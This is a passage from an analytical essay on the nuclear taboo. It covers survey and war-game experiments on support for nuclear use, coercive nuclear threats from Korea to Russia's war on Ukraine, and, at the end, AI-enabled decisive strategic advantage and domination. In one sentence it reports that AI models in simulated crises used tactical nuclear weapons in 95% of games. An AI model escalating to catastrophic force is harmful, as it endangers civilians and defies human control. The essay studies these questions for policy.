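This result casts doubt on both the nuclear taboo and the idea that respect for civilian life holds Americans back, since a twentyfold increase in civilian deaths did not change many minds. Valentino and Sagan later repeated the work with the political scientist Janina Dill in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. According to Schwartz, the results were largely the same in all four countries, and most people were willing to approve of nuclear strikes that brought military advantages or saved their own soldiers.

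### Approving a strike and choosing one

In 2020, political scientists Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery criticized the Iran scenario as a fairly unrealistic hard case for the norm, partly because respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike and a costly ground war. Real governments can also negotiate, wait or withdraw.

Schwartz thought this a reasonable criticism and tested it when he ran his own version of the story on about 900 Americans in 2021. In his version, the war had already destroyed Iran's nuclear facilities and air force, and the purpose of killing 100,000 civilians was to force a surrender. He asked about an American strike in several ways, and the answers differed a great deal:

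- 53.7% would approve if the president ordered the strike.
- About 43% thought it would be ethical.
- 40.1% preferred it to continuing the ground war.
- About a third preferred it to withdrawing all the troops before Iran surrendered.

Some people must therefore have approved of a strike they considered unethical, and others approved of one they would not have chosen. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found something similar. According to a digest by the War Prevention Initiative, respondents in their experiments were more likely to support a nuclear attack when the president had decided on it than when they had to decide themselves, perhaps because people rally behind a president in a crisis.

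The widely reported majorities for nuclear use thus partly measure willingness to back a president. Schwartz replies that approval matters more in politics than preference, because leaders care more about how voters react to a decision than about what voters would have chosen beforehand. He is probably right about leaders' incentives, but what people would choose themselves is a better measure of whether they hold a norm, and two-thirds of his respondents would rather have abandoned the war than bombed the city.

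### Reminding people of the rules

Carpenter and Montgomery also reran the Iran experiment, this time reminding some respondents of the ethical and legal norms against attacking civilians, and support for destroying the city fell. They concluded that these norms do restrain people, and that the original survey had not prompted respondents to think about them.

Koch and Wells got a similar effect by describing what a nuclear explosion does to a city and the people in it. Telling respondents explicitly that the enemy might retaliate also lowered support. Political Violence at a Glance's *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?* connects their result to General Groves, who told a Senate committee in November 1945 that radiation was a pleasant way to die. Groves feared that the public would make the bomb unusable if it knew more, and the experiment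 suggests that such knowledge does reduce support for using it.

Sagan, Valentino, Schwartz and other sceptics reasonably answer that the test of a norm has to make breaking it worthwhile. Americans could easily oppose torture before September 2001, but the norm against it gave way soon afterwards, when some officials thought torture might be useful. If people follow a norm only when a researcher has just reminded them of it, they may not follow it in a war.

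In a real crisis, though, people would hear both reminders of the law and arguments for saving soldiers, so it is hard to say whether experiments that include the reminders are more realistic than those that don't. Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, have begun to study how people respond to conflicting information about nuclear use. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, the Stanford centre where Sagan works, reports that Americans' attitudes can shift with the arguments they encounter in the press and with how conflicting information reaches them.

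Surveys about enemies with nuclear weapons find much more opposition to nuclear use. In an experiment by Lauren Sukin, most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs. In another study, Russians disapproved of a nuclear attack on NATO significantly more than of a conventional one. These results are compatible with a norm, but fear of retaliation would also produce them.

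### Strikes by allies and rivals

Dulles and other Cold War officials feared that nuclear use would turn allies against the United States. To see whether such fears are justified, Schwartz tested whether people judge a nuclear strike by another country more harshly than one by their own country.

He told about 800 Americans that the United States, France, Russia or Pakistan had destroyed the Islamic State laboratory with a nuclear weapon. Approval was 53.8% for an American strike and 54.3% for a French one, but about 40% for a Russian strike and 44% for a Pakistani one. In the Iran story, 48.9% approved of an Israeli strike and 53.7% of an American one, but the difference was not significant. A survey of more than 650 Indians found the same pattern, with 55.7% approving of an Indian strike on the laboratory, 54.5% of an American strike, and significantly fewer of a Pakistani strike.

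In *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, written for a wider audience, Schwartz (2024) puts support for nuclear strikes by foreign countries at between 37 and 54%. He attributes this support to loyalty. People who support violence usually think it is right because it protects their own group, and they count allies as part of that group. Among the Americans who thought the strike on the laboratory was ethical, 89% approved of it, compared with 17% of those who thought it unethical. On this view, moral feeling does not reliably favour restraint and can make people more willing to accept the use of nuclear weapons.

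The theory deserves some caution because Schwartz predicted, before he saw the data, that people would support an ally's strike less than their own country's. Only about 200 to 230 people read each version of each story, so the experiments could have missed a real drop of several points. Most of the comparisons also do not test what Dulles feared, the reaction of exposed allies in Europe. Schwartz asked Americans about a French nuclear strike in a third country's desert. The Indian survey comes closer because it shows the public of a friendly country tolerating an American strike, but that strike hit terrorists and put no Indians at risk.

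Schwartz does not reject the norm entirely. A large share of respondents opposed nuclear use even though his stories emphasised its benefits, which he takes as evidence of real aversion in part of the public.

### From 100 dead soldiers to 40,000

In most versions of the Iran story, fighting on would kill 20,000 Americans, far more than the United States has lost in any recent war. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, published in the Texas National Security Review in June 2026, reports experiments that varied this number. The participants were 2,957 American adults, who took part in September and October 2024, before the real war with Iran. In the fictional war, the United States was certain to win but would first lose another 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 soldiers. One version gave no number and mentioned only political tension and public opposition at home. The alternative to fighting on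 was a nuclear strike that would end American losses and kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians.

When the story gave no number of American dead, 13.8% of respondents preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 people. That share rose to 50% when the story gave a figure of 40,000. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. More than a fifth of respondents were willing to use a nuclear weapon to save 100 soldiers.

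Across the whole study, about 70% of choices were for continuing the ground war, and many who chose it called nuclear weapons evil or the killing of civilians unacceptable. In the 2017 study, respondents were about as likely to prefer the nuclear strike as to approve of it. Schwartz, who found a wide gap between preference and approval in 2021, suggests the norm may have strengthened a little. That is possible, but the studies recruited people in different ways, and the 2026 sample was well educated and split evenly between the parties by design.

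All the participants then learned that the military had found two possible targets in the city, one where the bomb would kill 100,000 people and one where it would kill 2 million, and chose again between the two strikes and the ground war. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40%. One participant who switched to supporting a nuclear strike called the smaller one "kind of like a bargain". Among those who had first seen only the smaller strike, total support hardly changed.

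When people could compare the two strikes, only 4 or 5% chose the one that would kill 2 million. This makes the 2017 result look less callous, because most people care about the difference between 100,000 and 2 million deaths when they see both numbers, but have trouble feeling it when they see only one. The comparison did not make people more restrained overall, though. Some found the smaller strike acceptable because they could compare it with a worse one, and real military staffs usually offer a president several options.

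The researchers also counted how many of eight punitive opinions each person held, such as that murderers should face the death penalty or that some people deserve to suffer. Those who held five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held none or one. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose the smaller strike (43.5% against 20.6%), but there was no gap between the most punitive members of each party. The researchers infer that punitiveness explains most of the party difference. However, several of the eight opinions concerned guns, abortion and the southern border, so the count partly measures party affiliation.

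Women supported nuclear strikes more than men did in all ten surveys that gave a number of American deaths, and less than men did when the story gave no number. This suggests that women were more concerned with protecting the troops, and it does not fit the common assumption that they are less willing to use force.

### Officials, officers and legislators

The most common objection to this work is that it studies members of the public, who do not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. *Atomic Aversion* had suggested that leaders might not think very differently. Schwartz adds that in a review of 162 pairs of experiments, members of the public and elites responded in the same direction in over 98% of cases. On nuclear weapons, however, the two groups seem to respond in the same direction from very different starting points.

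The political scientist Reid Pauly studied war games that the American government held in secret during the Cold War, in which officials played out fictional crises. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and in one game they gave "world revulsion" as a reason. War games imitate a crisis better than questionnaires do, because players argue with colleagues and see what their moves lead to. But players also know that their colleagues are watching, so a player may hold back because he shares the norm or because he does not want to look reckless. AI models that played simulated crises for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games.

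Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran matching experiments on the American public, before and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and on American military officers and strategists. The professionals were significantly more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Within the public, people who knew or cared more about the subject were also more reluctant. Logan attributes these differences to most people rarely thinking about nuclear weapons and knowing little about them. If he is right, the high support in public surveys may reflect unfamiliarity more than conviction.

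Officials who are reluctant to use nuclear weapons might still do so if the public wanted it. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 103 members of the British parliament and on American and British government employees who worked on policy. Each person played the national security adviser and read a memo about a crisis. In the first crisis, the president or prime minister had publicly threatened Iran with a nuclear response if it used chemical weapons. Iran used nerve agents anyway and killed at least 4,700 American or British troops and 6,100 local civilians. A limited nuclear strike had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile, and a large conventional strike had a moderate chance.

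One version of the memo cited a poll in which 81% of citizens supported a nuclear response, and the other cited a poll in which 81% opposed it. Another scenario was a war in which Pakistan had used four small nuclear bombs on Indian troops, and it included a similar poll of Indians. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for a public opposed to nuclear use and the second is for a public in favour.

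| Sample | Would advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Think their own leader would prefer one | Think India's leader would prefer nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 US government employees | 34% → 57% | 48% → 67% | 61% → 82% |
| 406 UK government employees | 26% → 42% | 37% → 59% | 58% → 83% |
| 103 UK parliamentarians | 19% → 35% | 23% → 36% | 64% → 77% |

Public opinion moved the advice of all three groups by 16 to 23 points. Earlier experiments on conventional force found similar effects, including 16 points among members of the Israeli parliament and 15 among American officers. Politics seems to influence nuclear decisions about as much as decisions on conventional force.

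The result for British legislators is less certain because it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With about 50 legislators in each group, the rise from 19 to 35% represents about eight people. The government employees were recruited through a paid survey site, and probably few of them had ever advised anyone on nuclear weapons. Still, a third of the Americans would have advised a nuclear strike even with four-fifths of the public opposed.

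The Iranian crisis in the experiment resembles the one President Bush considered in December 1990, when he privately ruled out a nuclear reply to Iraqi chemical weapons. More than half of the American employees would have advised a nuclear reply if the public had been in favour. But restraint was harder in the experiment than it was for Bush, because the fictional president had already made an explicit nuclear threat in public and would have had to back down.

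In another crisis scenario, North Korea had struck first with nuclear weapons, killing more than 40,000 people. Participants were more willing to advise a nuclear response than in the Iran scenario, and the poll had less effect. It raised support by 9 to 11 points, a statistically significant increase only among the British employees. Smetana and colleagues suggest that public opinion may matter less once someone else has broken the taboo.

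### Whether any of this is a taboo

Schwartz's examples of taboos in the strict sense are incest and cannibalism. The public does not regard nuclear weapons this way in America or in any other country where researchers have tested these scenarios. Even when the fictional war in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* gave no number of American lives at risk, one in seven respondents chose to bomb the city. The surveys do show a milder norm. Most people prefer another option if they have one, but this preference weakens as more of their own soldiers are at risk.

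Tannenwald has replied to Sagan and his colleagues that the taboo is "increasingly an elite phenomenon". Logan's study of officers and Pauly's war games support her, but her reply changes the theory, because Eisenhower and Dulles were restrained by a norm that other people held. If it is now mainly officials who believe in the taboo, a president who wants to use the bomb has less to fear from voters, and the officials around him may give way when they see the polls.

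Leaders may also hold back because they overestimate the outcry that nuclear use would cause. Schwartz thinks this mistaken belief could keep deterring them, but he notes that it may not last once they see contrary evidence, which his own surveys provide.

None of the experiments reproduces the position of a leader who has to decide within minutes or hours and live with the result. Responsibility might make a leader more cautious, as it did Koch and Wells's respondents when the decision was theirs. Fear and anger might make a leader less cautious, but no ethics committee would approve an experiment to test this. A president also may not think like Logan's officers, because presidents come from the public and often have not studied nuclear strategy. In the United States, the president alone can order a first strike. Schwartz would require the vice president to agree and the attorney general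 to certify that the order was legal.

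## Nuclear threats from Korea to Ukraine

Tannenwald's definition of "use" excludes threats, so a leader who threatens a nuclear strike but never carries it out has not broken the taboo. The taboo does little for weaker states if a threat alone makes them give way, so it matters how often threats alone have worked.

Most nuclear threats are meant to deter an attack. Coercion is usually harder, partly because everyone can see the target giving in.

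### Korea in 1953 and Vietnam in 1969

The most famous nuclear threat of the 1950s, a warning credited with ending the Korean War, may never have been made. In early 1953 the truce talks were stuck on prisoners of war. China and North Korea wanted all their captured soldiers back, and the United States refused to return those who did not want to go. The armistice of July 1953 largely gave Washington what it had demanded, and Eisenhower and Dulles later credited a nuclear warning for that outcome.

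According to the American record of their meeting in Delhi that May, Dulles told Nehru that if the negotiations collapsed, the United States would probably make a stronger military effort, which might widen the war. He did not mention atomic weapons, and Nehru denied passing anything on, although the usual story is that Dulles sent the warning through him. China had made its main concession on 30 March, seven weeks before Dulles reached Delhi and less than a month after Stalin's death, when it proposed handing prisoners who refused to go home to a neutral country. It accepted the final terms in June, so a warning could still have helped at the end. But Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, leave 1953 off their list of nuclear threats because none of the ways in which Washington supposedly delivered one stands up to scrutiny.

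Nixon had been Eisenhower's vice president, and he believed the story. In 1969 he wrote privately to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, that without a serious breakthrough by 1 November he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force". After Ho rebuffed him, Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert from 13 to 30 October, hoping to worry the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to settle. The Air Force stopped combat training flights, readied more bombers and flew nuclear-armed B-52s in circles over the polar ice.

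The alert achieved nothing, which Downes and Glaser blame on its design. Nixon wanted the Soviets to notice it but not the American public, so he kept it so small that it looked like a bluff. He also failed to connect it clearly to Vietnam, so Soviet leaders had to guess what he wanted and might even have thought it concerned their border conflict with China. Public opinion seems to have weakened the threat without preventing it, though Nixon had as much reason to fear opponents of the war as opponents of nuclear weapons.

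The Soviet Union had more success in the same year when it used nuclear threats to press China to return to talks about their border. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, but China did not return. In August, Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a nuclear strike on the real facilities, and China came back to the talks.

### Counting threats

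The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann have tried to measure whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others in general. *Standoffs* (2017) uses Sechser's list of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force if it did not get it. Because some threats involved several challengers or several targets, the list contains 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs.

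Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded in ten cases, or 20%, while challengers without nuclear weapons succeeded in 32%. When only the challenger had the bomb, it succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 33% otherwise. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that having the bomb does not help a challenger, but not that it hurts.

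They give several reasons. A state that makes a threat often wants to obtain something, such as a town or a group of hostages, which a nuclear weapon is more likely to destroy. Using one would also bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. A state might accept these consequences to survive, but a state making demands is rarely fighting for survival, so its target doubts the threat. The list of failures includes several cases where the target could have given in without losing much. North Korea did not release the crew of the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, under threat in 1968, and Iran did not release the American embassy hostages in 1979.

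Matthew Kroenig came to the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), which appeared in the same journal issue as Sechser and Fuhrmann's first version. He starts from Schelling's idea of brinkmanship. Neither of two nuclear states can sensibly choose a nuclear war, but each can raise the risk of one and hope the other backs down first. Kroenig argues that the state with more weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a higher risk and wins more often.

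The two studies disagree partly because they count different things.

| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Main cases | 210 episodes with a threat, by nuclear and non-nuclear states | 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in 20 crises |
| What qualifies | A demand for change backed by a threat of force | An international crisis, with or without a threat |
| What counts as success | The target meets every demand and the challenger uses no force | The state achieves its goals in the crisis |
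| Finding | Nuclear weapons and superiority do not help | The state with more nuclear weapons is likelier to win |

The crisis data that Kroenig used include the Congo in 1964, when American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages from rebels. The data record this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because Moscow had denounced the operation, even though the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite an estimate that about 85% of the crises in this collection contain no coercive threat. Many studies of crises also count the Gulf War as an American success because the coalition won, although a study of threats would count it as a failure, since Iraq ignored the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight.

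For the question of whether threats get results, Sechser and Fuhrmann's definition is the better one. But their data have problems too. Kroenig (2013) complained on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that hardly anything in them predicts success except a show of force, and that some of their statistical models make military weakness look like an advantage. He thought this so implausible that the data must be faulty. A commenter answered that the result for conventional strength was significant in only one of 69 models. (Kroenig counted seven.)

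A more basic problem is that powerful states may demand more. Suppose a strong state demands 90% of a disputed territory and a weak one demands 30%, and each gets its way half the time. Their success rates are the same, but the strong state gains three times as much. Weak states may also avoid crises they expect to lose, which would make their threats look effective. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for this kind of bias and found that 51% of nuclear states' demands were about territory or leadership, compared with 72% of other states' demands. This counters the objection that nuclear states pick harder fights, but it does not measure how much of a territory they wanted.

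Few of the cases in either study involved a nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser put the share at 12% of the threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data and 17% of Kroenig's cases. They also searched for demands that a state had backed with an open or implied nuclear threat, and found ten since 1945.

| Year | Who threatened whom | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Obtained |
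| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | They left, very likely for other reasons |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Refused |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Refused |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Obtained, with concessions on both sides |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China (two threats) | Return to border talks | Refused, then obtained |
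| 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Refused |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | Dropped, very likely for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorist groups | Little lasting change |

That is three successes in ten, and the first, against Japan, came after the United States had already destroyed Hiroshima. Without Japan it is two in nine, which is too few cases to support a rate. Even the successes are arguable. Sechser and Fuhrmann call the Soviet victory over China "feeble". Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, argue from the documents that the leaders managing these crises found superiority irrelevant at best and sometimes a source of dangerous pressure.

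Downes and Glaser think that the outcome of a nuclear threat depends on whether the target expected it. A government that enters a crisis knowing it may face a nuclear threat has already decided that the issue is worth the danger, so the size of the arsenals is a poor guide to who will give way. A government surprised by the threat has not made that decision, and a large nuclear advantage can then be decisive. Japan in 1945 is their clearest example. The theory fits their cases, but there are few of them. If it is right, a state whose rivals did not know the size of its lead could coerce them more easily than the United States usually could with its well-known arsenal.

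Brinkmanship also requires leaders to give up some control, which Sechser and Fuhrmann find they seldom want to do, though automation might change that. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, gave British members of parliament and members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to help. Explicit nuclear threats were more believable and more effective than vague ones. Schwartz and Horowitz also found some evidence, though not consistent across the samples, that a threat worked better when Russia had handed the launch decision to an automated system.

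### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders and not to threaten or attack it. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* points out that if one of them broke that promise, the agreement provided only for an appeal to the UN Security Council, where each of the three could veto any action.

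When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. The United States did not raise its own alert level. MacDonald (2022) notes in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* that it also postponed a missile test that could have looked provocative.

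Russia demanded that NATO stay out of the war, which was deterrence, although in support of an invasion. Its other demands were coercive. It wanted Western countries to stop arming Ukraine, and later it wanted Ukraine to accept the loss of territory.

The danger seemed greatest that autumn. Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region in September, and Russian troops around Kherson risked being trapped against a river. On 21 September Putin said that Russia would defend its territory with every means it had and that he was not bluffing. Nine days later he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions and said that the United States had set a precedent by destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, writes that nuclear risk had not been so prominent since the Cuban missile crisis. He cites an index of Russian nuclear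 statements and foreign responses that runs to 257 pages and stops in June 2023.

American officials answered in public and in private. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in late September that any nuclear use would have "catastrophic consequences" for Russia, and that American officials had told the Russian government in more detail what they would be. President Joe Biden said in October that the risk of "Armageddon" was the highest since 1962. But officials repeatedly said they saw no sign of Russia preparing its weapons. In November William Burns, the director of the CIA, warned his Russian counterpart about nuclear use at a meeting in Ankara.

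India and China mattered because Russia was relying on them to buy its oil. In September Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, told Putin in front of cameras that this was not an era of war. In October his defence minister told Russia's that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons, because using them would violate the basic tenets of humanity. On 4 November Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, told the German chancellor that countries should oppose the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. Later that month the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared using or threatening to use nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

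Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November 2022 without using nuclear weapons, but it kept making threats. In November 2024 Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine. The previous version had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that endangered the existence of the state. The new one required only that such an attack critically threaten the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. Under the new doctrine, Russia would also treat an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, which plainly described Ukraine and the United States.

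Biden had just allowed Ukraine to fire longer-range American missiles into Russia. Ukraine fired some on the day Putin approved the doctrine, and Russia responded with a new type of missile that carried no nuclear warhead. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed some of the bombers that carry Russia's nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* stresses that Moscow had long said a conventional attack on such forces could bring a nuclear reply, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

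Russia's nuclear threats got it part of what it wanted. NATO sent no troops to fight, though it might have stayed out of a war with a large conventional power anyway. *Averting acute escalation in Russia’s war against Ukraine* finds that nuclear intimidation had some success in limiting Western military aid. Western governments hesitated for months over tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles, then sent them. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, thinks the threats constrained Biden but had lost much of their force by late 2025. Ukraine did not surrender, but the delays may have harmed it greatly, so the threats can't be called a failure just because they did not win the war.

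### Why Russia did not use the bomb

Some accounts credit American deterrence. The blog post *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* says that senior Russian officers discussed in October 2022 when and how to use a tactical nuclear weapon, and that Putin backed down because he believed Biden would carry out his threat. The discussions may well have taken place, but nobody outside the Kremlin knows what Putin concluded from them.

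Others emphasise the role of China and India. Burns said in December 2022 that the concerns Xi and Modi had raised were having an effect on the Russians. The taboo could have restrained Putin through other people's objections, as it did Eisenhower. But Putin could have feared losing his main customers without caring why they objected. Xi and Modi also had their own reasons to fear the precedent, since both their countries have nuclear-armed rivals.

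Nuclear weapons might also have done Russia little good, because Ukrainian troops were spread along a front of hundreds of miles and offered few targets worth a nuclear strike. And the disaster that American officials feared did not happen, because Russia got its soldiers out of Kherson in fairly good order. This weakens all the other explanations, since if the moment for using the bomb never came, we cannot learn much from the case about what would have stopped Putin if it had. Perkovich also warns that loose talk about nuclear danger creates more fear for leaders who want to exploit it.

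Putin's remark about Hiroshima is hard to explain if he believed in the nuclear taboo. But it suggests he felt some need to justify himself, which he would not have felt about an artillery barrage.

### The norm in late 2026

*Ukraine and the New Way of War* (2026) says the belief that nuclear use had become unthinkable was always too optimistic, and much of what has happened since 2022 supports that. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. A month later, according to Real Clear Defense's *Escalation Without Detonation* (2026), the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev accused Britain and France of planning to transfer nuclear weapons and threatened a "symmetrical response". Preble and Ruiz put the cost of the American nuclear modernisation programme at $1.7 trillion and rising, with no serious arms control effort alongside it.

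None of this is direct evidence about the norm against using nuclear weapons. That norm developed while the superpowers were building tens of thousands of them, so it can evidently survive without limits on their number. Losing inspections and regular talks may do more harm in a crisis than losing the limits.

The restraint on testing has weakened too. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the United States has never ratified. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary later said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. At the time, North Korea was the only country to have announced a nuclear explosion this century. A new series of explosive tests would make nuclear explosions familiar again, though it would not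 break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and at least 70 have ratified it. The treaty bans possessing and using nuclear weapons and, unlike the taboo, also bans threatening to use them. No nuclear-armed state has joined. Supporters hope to shame the states that stay out, but so far the treaty mostly reflects the views of countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up.

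Recent wars are more encouraging. They have extended the record of nuclear non-use since 2022, though without putting it under much more strain. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 with aircraft, drones and missiles, and neither used a nuclear weapon. Israel and the United States bombed Iran that June, and the United States went to war with Iran again in 2026, but neither attacker used a nuclear weapon. No nuclear-armed state came close to losing any of these wars, and India and Pakistan could each have retaliated against a nuclear strike.

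Precise low-yield weapons may strain the nuclear taboo more than any threat. In 2018 the American government decided to put a low-yield warhead on submarine missiles to make nuclear use less likely, arguing that Russia might otherwise think it could get away with using a small weapon. But James Cartwright, a retired general who once commanded American nuclear forces, had asked in 2017 whether real precision would make the weapons more usable, and answered, "It could be." Some scholars who want to reduce civilian deaths would limit nuclear weapons to targets that conventional ones cannot reliably destroy. Iran has at least one such target, a deeply buried site in thinly populated mountains.

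Drones made assassination easier to defend. Governments had mostly treated it as illegitimate, but once they could kill one person from a distance and harm fewer bystanders, they could defend "targeted killing" as careful self-defence. Officials could make a similar case for very small and accurate nuclear bombs, as Wohlstetter did in the 1980s. Dulles's version of the argument failed in 1957, and there is some evidence that it would still fail. Russians in a survey experiment did not support even a demonstration explosion in an empty area, which suggests that they objected to the explosion itself as well as to the deaths.

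### What a copy of the taboo would leave out

MacDonald argues that threats weaken the taboo without directly violating it, because they make nuclear use sound like an ordinary option. That is plausible, and the statements from Delhi, Beijing and the G20 show that governments can condemn threats when they want to. But Russia suffered little for its threats, and it kept making them after the G20 had called them inadmissible.

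The nature of nuclear weapons has protected non-nuclear states from coercion better than any rule about threats has. A nuclear bomb tends to destroy what its owner wants, and using one would cause such outrage that threatened states often doubt it will happen. The taboo adds to that outrage, so it indirectly makes coercion harder.

Decisive AI superiority, if anyone achieved it, might not have either of these drawbacks. Suppose a state could shut down a rival's power grid and switch it back on when the rival complied. The shutdown would destroy little and might kill few people, so the target would have good reason to believe the threat, and the rest of the world would have less reason for outrage. If the target gave in before its grid was shut down, the state would not have broken a norm against using AI to attack other countries.

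A norm against domination would therefore have to cover threats from the start. The UN Charter already forbids the threat of force as well as its use, but states have often ignored the ban on threats, partly because they disagree about which threats are defensive. In 1962 Washington regarded the Soviet missiles in Cuba as the provocation, while Moscow said they were there to deter an American invasion. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* questions which of the two governments Sechser and Fuhrmann should have labelled the challenger. Governments would have to agree on which demands a dominant state may not make before they could tell whether it had broken a norm against coercion.

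## 2014 to 2026: claims to AI dominance and calls for restraint

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would far exceed people at nearly every mental task, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a group that could dominate the world would choose to. He called such a group's position a "decisive strategic advantage", a term later writers adopted. The group might use its advantage to form a "singleton", his term for a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. A singleton could be a tyranny or a democratic world government, so it would not necessarily involve domination.

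### Why a human group might hold back

Bostrom gives five reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it. One is that extra resources are worth less to people who already have plenty. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much, even though the gamble breaks even on average. Another is that people don't always pursue the best possible outcome. They may stop once things are good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the consequences, or act as they think someone in their position should. A third is that they are unsure what would follow. Revolutions have often disappointed the people who made them, and leaders hesitate to take an irreversible step that breaks a norm and has no precedent.

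Conspirators also have to fear one another. Suppose sixty people in a group of a hundred could seize power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Anyone might end up among the losers, so everyone has a reason to uphold the norms that prevent the first step. Bostrom's last reason is cost, in which he includes moral and political costs as well as lives and money.

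Of the five reasons for restraint, only the refusal to do certain things whatever the consequences resembles a taboo. The others are mostly prudential, and AI could weaken several of them. For example, a ruler who needs few human helpers has fewer conspirators to fear. *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China by the American AI company Anthropic, argues that authoritarian governments have had to rely on human enforcers and that powerful AI may end that reliance. Bostrom also doubted that any of the five reasons would restrain a superintelligent machine that had the advantage itself.

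His historical example is the American nuclear monopoly, though he calls the analogy vague. He thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage then and for some time afterwards, or could have built one. It could have produced many more bombs and threatened to destroy the industry behind any rival's nuclear programme, a course he says Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured. Or it could have used the bomb as a bargaining chip to secure a United Nations that had no vetoes and held a nuclear monopoly itself. He sees the Baruch plan as a version of this. In his view, the losses from conquest by nuclear war would have been far too great.

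The monopoly years support this explanation less than he suggests, because the United States had so few bombs. A commenter on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The early 1950s are a better example, because by then the United States had hundreds of bombs and the Soviets still had few means of delivering theirs. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, says that Eisenhower balked at the death toll of a preventive war, saying there "aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". He was objecting to the war's consequences, and it is unclear whose streets he meant.

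Better technology could make disarming other countries less destructive. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged. He thinks a first strike would then be much more tempting. He also imagines a country that uses extremely effective propaganda to persuade foreign populations to lay down their arms. If it did so to create a fair world government, he is not sure there would be a cogent moral objection.

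The nuclear taboo applies whatever the purpose of using the bomb. A norm against domination through AI that made an exception for good intentions would exempt nearly everyone likely to break it, since most people who want to run the world believe they would do it well.

### The argument that AI could defeat nuclear weapons

Whether AI could give a country decisive superiority depends mostly on nuclear weapons, because a country that can still destroy its attacker's cities is not at the attacker's mercy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to build superintelligence, states that the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage only if the technology undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

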